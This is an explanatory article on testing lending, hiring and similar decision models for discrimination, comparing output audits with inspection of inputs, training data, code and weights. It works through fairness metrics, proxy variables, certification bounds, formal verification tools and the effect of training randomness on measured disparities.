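# Testing AI models for discrimination by their outputs and by inspecting how they are built

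## Two ways to look for discrimination in a model

Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. These models take in facts about a person and return a score or a decision, based on patterns a computer found in past cases. Even if nobody planned it, they can disadvantage people who share a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination.

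An auditor can check a model for discrimination by inspecting its construction, meaning its inputs, training data, objective, code and weights. The auditor can also run an output audit, judging the model only by the decisions or scores it gives. Whether inspection is enough on its own matters in practice because it determines what a provider (the company or public body that builds or runs the model) should hand over.

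### A lending model from data to decision

Imagine a bank that wants to automate its decisions on personal loans. Its developers collect the files on 40,000 loans that staff granted over the past ten years. From each file they keep four inputs (income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode) and one outcome, whether the borrower repaid. They leave out race. They choose the probability that a borrower defaults within two years as the objective, meaning the quantity the model should predict. The training code goes through the files many times, adjusting the model's weights until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes well. The weights are the numbers that determine how much each input counts and in what combination. The finished model estimates each new applicant's probability of default, and a final line of code approves anyone below 10 per cent and refuses the rest.

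An inspector who reads the list of inputs can see that it includes postcode but not race. Postcode may be a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected characteristic, because in many cities people of different races live in different districts. The inspector would learn from the training data which neighbourhoods and income levels the 40,000 files cover and which they hardly cover. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that over- or under-representing a population in the training data can bias a model. They add that the same data can yield many different models, depending on other training choices, so an inspector cannot tell from the data alone how the finished model behaves.

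The objective is worth examining separately, because a bank that predicted profit per loan instead of default would rank the same applicants differently. Cen and Alur give a real example from outside lending. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and toxic content. Examining the objective early might have pushed Facebook to justify that weighting or drop it.

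The inspector learns the order of the steps and the 10 per cent cut-off from the code, and would notice if the bank sent some applicants through a separate process. Together with the code, the weights specify the trained model exactly. How much a person can learn from reading them depends on the type of model. In a simple formula they work like a points table, but a large neural network has millions or billions of unlabelled weights.

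An output auditor can work from a list of applicants, the model's decision on each one, and the group each belongs to, without inspecting how the model was built. The list can come from the bank's records, or the auditor can run applications through the model, including invented ones. Some measures also require the true outcome, which here is whether the person repaid. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a method for auditing language models with few queries, assumes that the auditor has true outcomes and group membership for everyone in the test pool. That information is hard to get in lending. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and this bank did not record race. The missing race data reassures someone inspecting the model's inputs, but it makes outcomes harder to compare across racial groups.

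### What the provider lets the auditor see

With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and observe the model's outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

An auditor may get a model's development records, which include the training data, code, documentation and internal test results, with or without its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to these records "outside-the-box" access and distinguishes it from white-box access. The distinction matters because an auditor who has all the lending model's weights still cannot look up who was in the 40,000 files or why the developers kept postcode.

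Authors do not use these labels consistently. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses "black-box" for an auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions, "gray-box" for one who sees scores, and "white-box" for one who sees the raw numbers just before the model converts them into probabilities, even though that auditor has no access to the weights. The level of access also changes what the auditor measures. An auditor who sees only decisions compares approval rates, while the paper's method for auditors who see scores compares the groups' average scores. These measures can give different results, because two groups can have equal approval rates even when one group's scores are much closer to the cut-off.

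### Treatment and impact

US discrimination law has two central concepts, and each leads an auditor to look for different evidence. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, also called adverse impact, means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

People investigating an accusation of disparate treatment want to see the model's inputs. If the bank's model took race as an input and marked applicants down for it, the list of inputs and the weights would show it. If developers are accused of choosing postcode because it tracks race, the evidence is in development records, such as a memo explaining the choice. Cen and Alur point out that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions, which much of US law takes into account.

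Finding disparate impact requires measuring a practice's effects, because the practice itself looks neutral on paper. US lending rules long included an "effects test", which barred neutral practices that did disproportionate harm (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Federal regulators removed the test effective 21 July 2026, but it still applies to many mortgages and under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

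The legal concepts correspond only loosely to the testing methods. An auditor who tests outputs can look for disparate treatment with a paired test, submitting two applications that differ only in a sign of a protected characteristic and comparing the answers. A bank that defends a disparity as justified will probably have to explain how its model is built.

### Measuring a disparity

Suppose the output auditor takes 1,500 past borrowers whose loans have ended, learns from a survey which of two racial groups each belongs to, and runs the model on their files. The auditor knows who repaid because all of them received loans. But the test leaves out people whom the bank's staff refused.

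| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers tested | 1,000 | 500 |
| Model approves | 720 | 270 |
| Repaid | 800 | 375 |
| Repaid, but model refuses | 120 | 120 |
| Defaulted | 200 | 125 |
| Defaulted, but model approves | 40 | 15 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. It is 72 per cent for Group A (720 ÷ 1,000) and 54 per cent for Group B (270 ÷ 500). The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For Group B it is 0.75 (54 ÷ 72).

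That falls below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline that people often apply to other decisions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Justice Department called the guidelines that contain the rule unlawful in a June 2026 opinion, which the federal personnel office, OPM, cites. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, observe that people trying to make models fair often refer to the rule as a measure of legal compliance. In their example, 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants receive a benefit, a ratio of about 0.74.

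The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, whereas the impact ratio is one rate divided by the other. Here the gap is 72 − 54, or 18 percentage points. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes demographic parity, the condition in which this gap is zero, as a common choice in fairness evaluation. The gap and the ratio can give different impressions of the same rates. Approval rates of 92 and 74 per cent also differ by 18 points, but their ratio is just above the 0.8 threshold, so they would pass. Rates of 2 and 1 per cent differ by only one point but have a ratio of 0.5.

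Error rates by group compare the model's decisions with whether borrowers repaid. Among borrowers who repaid, the model wrongly refuses 120 of 800 in Group A, or 15 per cent, and 120 of 375 in Group B, or 32 per cent. Among those who defaulted, it wrongly approves 40 of 200 in Group A, or 20 per cent, and 15 of 125 in Group B, or 12 per cent. So a creditworthy member of Group B is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in Group A, while defaulters in Group A are more likely to be approved. Researchers say a model satisfies "equalised odds" when both error rates match across groups. When the groups repay at different rates, as they do here, a lender generally cannot satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity.

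### From matched job applicants to algorithm audits

Output audits are older than the AI models they are now used to test. *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 paper by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, traces them to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sent testers to detect racial discrimination in housing. The best-known version tests hiring. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter in a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of invented résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with White-sounding names such as Emily and Greg received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal, an advantage equivalent to eight extra years of experience.

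The researchers didn't need to know what the employers were thinking, which is much of the method's appeal. Sandvig and colleagues remark that researchers keep these studies "so simple that even a lawyer or judge can understand them". But the textbook chapter regards them as tests of blindness, meaning tests of whether a decision-maker directly uses race or sex, so they can miss disparities that arise through other information. The matched résumés held even the applicant's neighbourhood constant. Two loan applications that differed only in the applicant's name would likewise have the same postcode, so the bank's model would give them the same answer even if postcode accounted for the whole 18-point gap.

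Sandvig and colleagues proposed carrying the method over to internet platforms, and described five designs:

1. In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it.
2. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users what the platform showed them, or have users share their searches and results. This leaves the platform undisturbed, but memories are unreliable and the cause of any difference stays uncertain.
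3. In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated queries and records the results, without posing as a user.
4. In a sock puppet audit, programs impersonate users whose traits the researchers choose. This gives the most control, and it involves deception and a risk of prosecution under US computer-crime law.
5. In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer testers do the work of the sock puppets. The paper judged this the most promising design, in part because hiring people to use a website seemed legally safer than writing a program to do so.

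Only the code audit examines how a system is built. It had a precedent in airline reservations. After American Airlines rigged its booking system to list its own flights first, a 1984 US regulation required disclosure of such systems' ranking criteria and the weight of each. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this approach would work for modern platforms, because companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets and publishing them can help spammers. More fundamentally, they argued that people cannot work out what a complicated algorithm does just by reading it, since its behaviour depends on the data it processes. Reddit, a discussion site, had published much of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. An important tactic in that dispute was to run data through the code and check the output.

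### Three questions that audits mix

Whether a disparity exists, what causes it, and whether it is unacceptable are three separate questions. Readers of the lending table could easily treat them as one and conclude that the model discriminates against Group B.

Counting and statistics can settle whether a disparity exists. With 1,500 borrowers, chance would almost never produce a gap of 18 points. If the auditor had tested only 50 people in each group and found 36 and 27 approvals, the selection rates would still be 72 and 54 per cent, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about six times in a hundred. A digest of discrimination cases from the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development states that a disparity must be both large enough and statistically sound.

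The cause is harder to find. Members of Group B may have lower incomes on average. The model may score them lower because of their postcodes, even when their finances match those of Group A applicants. Or the training files may contain so few borrowers from Group B that the model predicts poorly for them, which would fit the high rate of wrongful refusals. An output auditor can test some of these explanations, for instance by comparing applicants with equal incomes or resubmitting files with the postcodes swapped. To test others, the auditor needs development records. Casper and colleagues argue that these records help trace a problem to a dataset or a developer's decision.

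Deciding whether the disparity is unacceptable takes legal and moral judgment as well as measurement. According to the National Law Review, the federal guidelines on hiring let an employer defend a procedure with adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan hold that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and they warn against treating a passed test as a certificate of fairness. A failed test needs interpretation too. Two banks' models could have the same selection rates, impact ratios and error rates even if one weighs income and debts while the other penalises certain postcodes whatever the applicant earns. A regulator might well excuse the first bank and pursue the second.

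## What can be proved from inputs, code and weights

### The dispute over disclosing code

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing a system's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it is fair, although many legal scholars have called for companies and agencies to open their automated decisions to inspection. Even experts miss simple mistakes when they read code. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used internet security software, came from a common programming error and went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Even a full inspection may miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. And when a model learns from data, its programmers never write the decision rule, so the source code shows only the learning method.

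Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of output audits. An auditor can try only a small share of the possible inputs and can learn little from the outputs about why two applicants got different answers. The article cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which shows that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether that program has a given non-trivial property. But a proof about one particular program may still be possible, especially if the program is as simple as a lending formula with four inputs.

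Kroll and colleagues propose instead designing systems so that someone can prove things about them, as aviation companies do with some flight software. A provider could prove, for example, that its model never takes race as an input, and could use cryptographic methods to do so while keeping the model secret. They admit that the tools are weaker for proving non-discrimination than for proving that a provider applied the same rule to everyone, because a proof of fairness needs a precise definition of fairness.

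Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that the cause of bias often lies outside the code. Kroll and colleagues describe having a hiring model accept some applicants at random to check whether it has underrated women. Kim points out that this works only if the employer measures performance fairly. If supervisors mark women down, or if harassment holds back their work, the randomly hired women will also seem to perform badly, and the new data will reinforce the old error. A reviewer could check every line of the code and find nothing wrong. Kim concludes that determining whether a system has discriminatory effects requires examining its actual outcomes, but concedes that audits cannot establish how the discrimination arose.

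Some output audits could also miss the bias in Kim's example. A comparison of hiring rates would show that the model selects few women. But if an auditor compared error rates and treated the supervisors' biased ratings as the true outcome, the model might appear accurate for both sexes.

The two articles also disagree about whether a company may act on what an audit finds. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost everyone in line for promotion was white. Kroll and colleagues take the ruling as a warning that the law may bar companies from correcting a model after the fact. Kim reads it more narrowly, as protecting people who had studied for and taken a particular exam, so that an employer can still change its model for future applicants. Kim cites a later appeals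 court decision that let the city of Buffalo adopt a new police promotion exam.

### What complete training records add

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, agree that reading code is not enough: "To know what an algorithm will do, one must run it." But they think algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who turned down a woman may not know whether he would have hired a man with the same record, but an investigator can test a model by changing the applicant's file and running the model again.

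The argument depends on separating two algorithms. The "trainer" learns from past cases, and the "screener" is the finished model that scores new applicants. People choose the outcome to predict, the inputs to make available and the training procedure, including which past cases to use. The trainer then produces the screener mechanically. So if a disparity goes beyond real differences between the groups, it must come from one of those choices, and an investigator who has the records can examine each one. If the investigator retrains the model on the same data and gets much better predictions, the provider either trained its model carelessly or tampered with it.

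All this is possible only if the provider keeps its training data and records, which Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require. Some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, update so quickly that the stored records may not be enough to reconstruct them.

Even with every file, all the code and all the weights, an investigator may be unable to tell where a model's bias came from. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview badly. A model trained on the people he hired, without data from the interviews, will underrate women, because the women in its files really did perform worse than their qualifications suggested. An investigator would find this pattern in the records but could not tell from them that the manager had produced it.

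### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

It is fairly easy to prove that a model does not receive race as an input, but this proves little about the model's effects. Suppose that 70 per cent of Group A and 30 per cent of Group B live in the northern half of a city, and that a model's only input is which half an applicant lives in. If it approves every applicant from the north and refuses every applicant from the south, it approves 70 per cent of Group A and 30 per cent of Group B, which is an impact ratio of 0.43.

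A model can use proxies for race without anyone planning it. As Kleinberg and colleagues explain, training selects whichever available inputs best predict the outcome, and those may include proxies. But finding neighbourhood in a model does not establish that it matters only because of race.

Deleting the proxies as well is hard. Kim notes that any sufficiently rich dataset probably contains some, and many also carry information that a lender has good reason to use. Kroll and colleagues give the example of zip codes, which can indicate both race and differences in local policy. Researchers can measure the effect of a given deletion in simulations, by removing inputs and retraining the model, but they cannot determine it from the list of inputs alone.

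Removing group membership from a model's inputs can sometimes make discrimination worse. Kroll and colleagues describe a social network that flags profiles as fake when the name is unusual. That may work for users of European descent, who mostly share a small stock of names, but some Native American cultures value unique names, so the system would wrongly flag their members more often. If group membership were an input, the system could treat unusual names differently for different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar example from college admissions. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, only a model that has race as an input can learn that those students do better than their letters suggest, and adjust for it.

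### A limit that follows from the inputs

A list of inputs cannot show what a model does, but data on the inputs can sometimes establish a limit on how differently any model could treat the groups. The limit depends on how well anyone could guess a person's group from the inputs. If the inputs contain almost no information about group membership, no model that relies only on them can treat the groups very differently.

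The right measure of how well a guesser identifies people's groups is the balanced error, which is the average of the share of Group A that it assigns to B and the share of Group B that it assigns to A. Tossing a coin gives a balanced error of 0.5. Assigning everyone to the larger group also gives 0.5, although its ordinary accuracy would be 90 per cent if that group made up 90 per cent of the population.

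Any lending model can serve as a guesser. Take the bank's model from the previous section, which approves 72 per cent of Group A and 54 per cent of Group B, and guess "A" for everyone it approves and "B" for everyone it refuses. This is wrong for the 28 per cent of Group A whom the model refuses and for the 54 per cent of Group B whom it approves. The balanced error is the average of the two, 0.41. In general, if the selection rates are *a* and *b*, with *a* the higher, then

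balanced error = ((1 − *a*) + *b*) ÷ 2 = (1 − (*a* − *b*)) ÷ 2.

Since *a* − *b* is the demographic parity gap, the gap equals 1 minus twice the balanced error. No model can beat the best possible guesser, because the model is itself one of the guessers. Therefore, for every model that uses these inputs,

parity gap ≤ 1 − 2 × (lowest achievable balanced error).

If the lowest achievable error is 0.45, no model on these inputs can have a gap above 0.10, and the auditor knows this without seeing the model. If the lowest error is 0.10, the gap could be anything from 0 to 0.80. A bank that approved everyone would have no gap, and a bank that approved exactly the people whom the best guesser assigns to Group A would have a gap of 0.80. A low error therefore shows only that a large gap is possible.

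In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proved a closely related theorem about the impact ratio. They wanted a test that would let companies keep their algorithms secret. If β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group, an impact ratio of 0.8 or less requires the other group's rate to be at least β ÷ 0.8, or 1.25β, so the gap is at least 0.25β. By the formula above, the balanced error is then at most 1/2 − β/8. If nobody can guess the group with an error that low, no model with selection rate β for the disadvantaged group can fail the four-fifths rule.

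The table applies both results to several values of the lowest achievable error.

| Lowest balanced error | Largest possible parity gap | Impact ratio must reach 0.8 if the less-selected group's rate is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 8% |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | no such rate |

The last column shows why the theorem is weak for selective decisions. With a lowest error of 0.45, an employer could hire 20 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other, a ratio of 0.5, and stay within the permitted gap. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that when a model selects almost nobody, the impact ratio can fail even if the balanced error is arbitrarily close to one half. Feldman and colleagues noticed that a company could exploit this by interviewing many members of the protected group without hiring them, which lowers the group's selection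 rate until the theorem no longer provides any guarantee.

They define disparate impact as an impact ratio of 0.8 or below. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to this usage in computer science because the federal guidelines treat a low ratio only as evidence, and only in certain employment decisions.

The limit holds only if the decisions depend on nothing except the listed inputs. Feldman and colleagues assume that the company is not secretly using the protected characteristic. A loan officer who meets applicants and overrides the model would also break the condition. The limit does not cover error rates. To cap the difference in wrongful refusals, an auditor would have to repeat the guessing exercise among borrowers who repaid, where the groups might be easier to tell apart.

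### Why one failed guess is not a proof

In practice, an auditor would train a classifier to guess the group and measure its error. Friedler describes this test in a set of slides, *Interpreting and Auditing Machine-Learning Algorithms*, and concludes that if the error is high, "any trained model is non-discriminatory". That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem requires the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, and one classifier's failure shows only that this classifier did not find a pattern.

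Suppose a bank records whether applicants rent or own their homes and whether their employers pay them weekly or monthly. In Group A, half are owners paid monthly and half are renters paid weekly. In Group B, half are owners paid weekly and half are renters paid monthly. Half of each group own their homes and half get monthly pay, so neither input alone helps predict an applicant's group. Logistic regression, a standard method that in its basic form adds up one weight per input, would do no better than chance, with a balanced error of 0.5. An auditor might wrongly conclude from this that no model using these inputs could produce a gap in approval rates. A model that considers the two inputs together can tell the groups apart perfectly, so it could approve all of Group A and none of Group B.

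Feldman and colleagues state that their certificate is correct on the assumption that the guesser is optimal. Finding the optimal guesser is computationally intractable in general, so they used an approximation. They tested it on the exam results of 118 firefighters from the *Ricci* case, 1,000 German credit records and 48,842 US income records. They altered each dataset to different degrees and trained three common types of classifier on the altered versions. When their test cleared a dataset, the classifiers' impact ratios were almost always at least 0.8, and the few exceptions were only slightly below. This is encouraging, but a bank might use a more flexible model than any of the three.

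The same paper's method for "repairing" data has a similar weakness. It adjusts one input at a time, shifting the values until both groups have the same distribution while keeping everyone's rank within their own group. In the example of rent and pay, each input already has the same distribution in both groups, so the method would change nothing and the groups would remain perfectly distinguishable. Repair can also make a classifier much less accurate. On the income data, balanced accuracy fell only from about 74 to 72 per cent, but on the German data it fell from about 72 to 50 per cent, no better than chance.

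Later researchers built the guesser into training. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), one network rewrites the inputs while a second, the adversary, is trained to guess the group from the rewritten inputs. The paper proves that the best possible adversary's score limits the parity gap of any classifier that uses the rewritten inputs. The adversary trained in practice may score lower than the best possible one, and *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) notes that the adversary's limited capacity leaves only approximate parity.

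A real certificate requires a minimum error rate that no guesser can beat. This is easy to find when the inputs take only a few values. In the city with two halves, the auditor can count how many of each group live in each half, and the best guess is "A" for the north and "B" for the south. That guess is wrong for 30 per cent of each group, so the gap can be at most 0.40, which is the gap produced by the model that approved the north. With many detailed inputs, there are too many combinations to count. *FARE* (2022) therefore aims to rewrite the data in a form for which the data's supplier can guarantee a maximum gap, whatever classifier anyone later trains on it. Even then, the supplier works from a sample. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) studies when a certificate computed from a sample is close to the true one, which applies to new applicants.

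### One rule, two populations

Suppose an inspector has the complete rule, with every weight. A bank gives 2 points for a high income, 1 point for five years in the same job and 1 point for low debts, and approves anyone with at least 2 points. It uses this rule in two towns. Group A has the same make-up in both. A large factory has closed in the second town, and most of the people who lost long-held jobs belonged to Group B.

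| Applicant | Decision | Group A, both towns | Group B, first town | Group B, second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Approve | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Lower income, long in job and low debts | Approve | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Lower income, only one of the two | Refuse | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Lower income, neither | Refuse | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| **Selection rate** | | **50%** | **50%** | **30%** |

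The selection rates are equal in the first town, but in the second the impact ratio is 0.6, below the four-fifths threshold. The inputs, code and weights are the same in both towns, so the inspector could not tell from them which result to expect.

The limit from the previous calculation is also the same for both towns. If the model is used only on these four types of applicant, the best guesser has a balanced error of 0.40 in each town, so the gap could be as large as 20 points. The actual gap is zero in one town and 20 points in the other. To find it, the inspector has to combine the rule with facts about who applies. Training data contains such facts about past applicants, but the factory may have closed since the bank collected the data.

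### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to replace testing with mathematical proof. In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews (2016) proposed treating fairness like other properties that programmers prove about software, such as never dividing by zero. Their method takes a decision program and a model of the population, and tries to prove or disprove that the program is fair to that population. The population model is a set of probabilities, which might specify how incomes are distributed in each group and how income relates to years in a job.

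*Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) turned this into a tool called FairSquare, which compares the selection rates of qualified people in a minority group and in the rest of the population. It looks for "boxes" of inputs in which everyone gets the same answer, such as all minority applicants with incomes between 40,000 and 50,000 and debts below 5,000. The population model gives the share of people in each box. Adding up the shares for boxes of approved minority applicants gives a minimum for their share of the population. Adding up the shares for boxes of everyone else gives a maximum, because if at least 85 per cent of the population are not approved minority applicants, at most 15 per cent can be.

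With each round the tool finds more boxes and the range narrows. Suppose that after a few rounds it has shown that the minority's selection rate is between 30 and 60 per cent and the majority's between 40 and 70. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.43 to 1.5, so the tool continues. Once the ranges have shrunk to 44–46 and 50–52 per cent, the ratio must lie between about 0.85 and 0.92, which proves that it is above a chosen threshold of 0.8.

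VeriFair, the tool in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), draws simulated people from the population model, runs the program on them and counts the outcomes. Its guarantee comes from statistical inequalities that bound how likely a sample's selection rate is to differ from the true rate by a given amount. With 10,000 simulated people from one group, for example, there is less than a one in a thousand chance that the measured rate is off by more than two percentage points. FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in theory because it never gives a wrong answer, whereas VeriFair accepts a tiny chance of error. The paper sets that chance so low that it has essentially no effect on the results.

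VeriFair is close to an output audit because it runs the model without interpreting the weights. Its running time therefore depends mainly on how many simulated people it needs and how long each run takes. FairSquare has to analyze the program's internal logic, which gets much harder as programs grow. The comparison of the two tools used small decision programs and stopped either tool if it ran for 900 seconds.

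Proofs of group fairness still depend on a model of the population. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, explains that group fairness criteria normally concern a distribution of people rather than a fixed test set, so the verifier has to reason about probabilities. It describes a 2025 method for neural networks that repeatedly splits the range of inputs and computes upper and lower limits for each part. All such proofs hold only for the population they assume. If the population model had described the first town in the example above, a verifier would have proved the bank's rule fair. After a factory closure changed the town, that proof would still have been mathematically correct but useless. For a model that reads free text, someone would have to supply probabilities for what members of each group write, which is far harder than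 describing incomes and debts.

Other tools need no population model because they check individuals. Fairify, which Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan introduced in 2023, divides a neural network's inputs into regions and searches each one for two similar people whom the network treats differently only because of a protected characteristic. *NNV3* (2026) reports results for a similar check on a small and a medium-sized network trained on the US income data. When only the protected characteristic changed, the tool certified that the decision stayed the same for 87 to 89 per cent of the people tested, in under a second each. When other inputs could also vary slightly, it certified fewer people as the permitted variation grew, and the medium-sized network took much longer to check. Such tools may overestimate the range of outputs a network can produce, so the lack of a certificate for a person does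 not prove discrimination. The paper leaves group fairness to future work.

Researchers are also trying to produce networks whose fairness can be proved. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) aims to achieve certified individual fairness through training, and *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims to repair networks with provable results.

The simplest individual check, which changes only the protected characteristic, is in effect a paired test whose result is proved, and it misses proxies for the same reason paired tests do. The model that approved only applicants from the north of the city would get a perfect result despite its 40-point gap.

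## Experiments that vary a model's construction and measure the outcomes

Researchers who control every part of a model's construction can change one part, retrain the model and measure the disparity in its outputs. The results help show whether someone with a full description of a model's inputs, data and code could predict how it will treat different groups.

### Removing inputs from a lending model

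Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, simulated a mortgage lender to test whether removing inputs removes disparities, using a method from Gillis and Spiess (2019), *Big Data and Discrimination*. The simulation starts with Boston-area mortgage application records, which contain more than 40 variables on each applicant and loan. To supply repayment outcomes, Gillis modeled which applications lenders had rejected, then scaled the model's rates to match public default statistics.

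Gillis then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict default using data on 2,000 of these borrowers. She applied it to another 2,000. Lenders charge riskier borrowers more, so a difference in predicted risk between white and minority borrowers would lead to a difference in interest rates.

The lender first left race out of the model. The model still predicted higher risks for minority borrowers, and the other variables contained a lot of information about protected characteristics. To measure how much, Gillis tried to predict age and marital status, which US lending law also protects, from the rest of the file. Gillis scored the predictions by the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The score was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older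 than the area's median age and 0.90 for marital status.

Next, the lender also dropped the ten variables most closely correlated with race. The gap between the groups' median predicted risks shrank but did not close. Part of the shrinkage had little to do with race, because all of a model's predictions move closer together when it has fewer inputs. Dropping variables based on their individual correlations with race also leaves in any combinations that reveal it, as in the example of rent and pay.

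Finally, the lender used only a short list of mostly traditional inputs, such as income, debt-to-income ratio and loan features. The predictions were closer together and less accurate. Gillis objects that such a list would keep excluding people with little credit history, who might benefit from the use of other data, such as rent payments. In 2010, about 11 per cent of US adults had no credit record, and another 8.3 per cent had one that a standard scoring model could not use.

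Removing race as an input can even widen a disparity, as in the earlier example of recommendation letters. Gillis simulated a similar case, in which colleges discriminate against one of two equally able groups and a model predicts default from college attendance. Adding race as an input brought the groups' predicted risks closer together.

Because the effect of removing an input is hard to predict, Gillis concludes that regulators should test outcomes. The lender would choose its inputs and pricing rule, and the regulator would apply the rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers. The regulator could keep this set secret so that the lender could not tailor the rule to it. It would then examine the prices, for instance by checking whether borrowers in similar financial positions pay the same. An automated rule exists before anyone has borrowed, so the regulator could run this test before the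 lender uses the rule. Gillis leaves open how large a disparity should count as discrimination, because the answer depends on what the law is meant to achieve.

Bartlett and colleagues still favor checking inputs, and in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* they propose a statistical test for each one. The test splits an input into a part that predicts the outcome, such as creditworthiness, and a remainder. If the remainder is correlated with a protected characteristic, the lender may not use the input. Gillis replies that even traditional credit inputs would probably fail the test, which might leave lenders unable to set individual prices.

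The simulation is better evidence that disparities persist after inputs are removed than of their size in real lending, because its default rates come from a model of past rejections. If Boston's lenders rejected minority applicants unfairly, the simulated defaults reflect some of that unfairness, and a model trained on them would learn it as if it were risk.

### Repeating the training without changing anything

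Training involves chance even when the inputs, data and code are held constant. A neural network usually starts from random weights, and the training code shuffles the order of the examples before each pass through the data. Developers can set a "seed", a number from which the computer generates these random choices, so that another run repeats them.

In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) repeated training runs with the same seed, network, data, settings, software and hardware, but the runs still produced different models. The differences came from the software, which does not always carry out a calculation in the same way. For example, when a processor adds many numbers in parallel, the order of the additions can vary, which changes the rounding. Across 22 techniques for reducing bias and five baselines, fairness measures differed by up to 12.6 percentage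 points between runs with identical setups.

In an example from a poster on the study by Qian (2022), one run scored 17.9 per cent on a measure of disparate impact and its rerun scored 20.4 per cent. One US legal case used a threshold of 20 per cent, so one model could pass and another fail even though their development records were the same. In 53 of 154 experiments, the technique used to reduce bias increased the variation in fairness compared with the baseline.

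Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, studied which source of chance matters most. They trained a small neural network on US census data to predict whether a person had a high income, and compared its error rates for men and women. They did 50 training runs varying both the starting weights and the order of the data, 50 varying only the starting weights, and 50 varying only the order.

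The order of the training data accounted for nearly all the variation in the disparity. Changing only the order made the disparity vary about as much as changing both the order and the starting weights, while changing only the starting weights hardly affected it. The researchers also tracked the disparity from one pass through the data to the next. It rose and fell almost in step in runs that shared the same order, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 in runs that shared only their starting weights. The correlations for the demographic parity gap were similar, at 0.96 and 0.03. Overall performance stayed fairly stable throughout, so a developer who monitored only that would not have noticed the changes in disparity.

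Ganesh and colleagues trace the effect to groups with few examples. High-income women were the rarest group in the data. Late in training, the share of them whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other group.

The researchers then showed that a developer could exploit this. They gave trained networks one more pass through the same data, arranged so that the last batches contained equal numbers of high- and low-income women. This reduced the disparity about as much as established techniques do. When those batches instead contained one high-income woman for every three low-income women, the disparity became worse than in networks without the extra pass, while overall performance was maintained. A developer could therefore increase a disparity without adding, removing or relabelling a single record. To detect this, an inspector would have to notice the ordering step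 in the code or have a log of the order.

Repeated training shows how much a disparity depends on chance, but it takes a lot of computation. Ganesh and colleagues found that, for their networks, they could use less by saving the intermediate versions from a single run. The disparities across 200 late passes of one run had nearly the same distribution as those across 200 separate runs. A provider that keeps such versions could tell an auditor how much the disparity might have varied.

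### Equal accuracy, unequal effects

A disparity can change while accuracy stays the same because accuracy depends on the number of errors, regardless of whom they affect. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in each group would repay. If two models make 20 errors each, both are 90% accurate, however the errors are divided between the groups.

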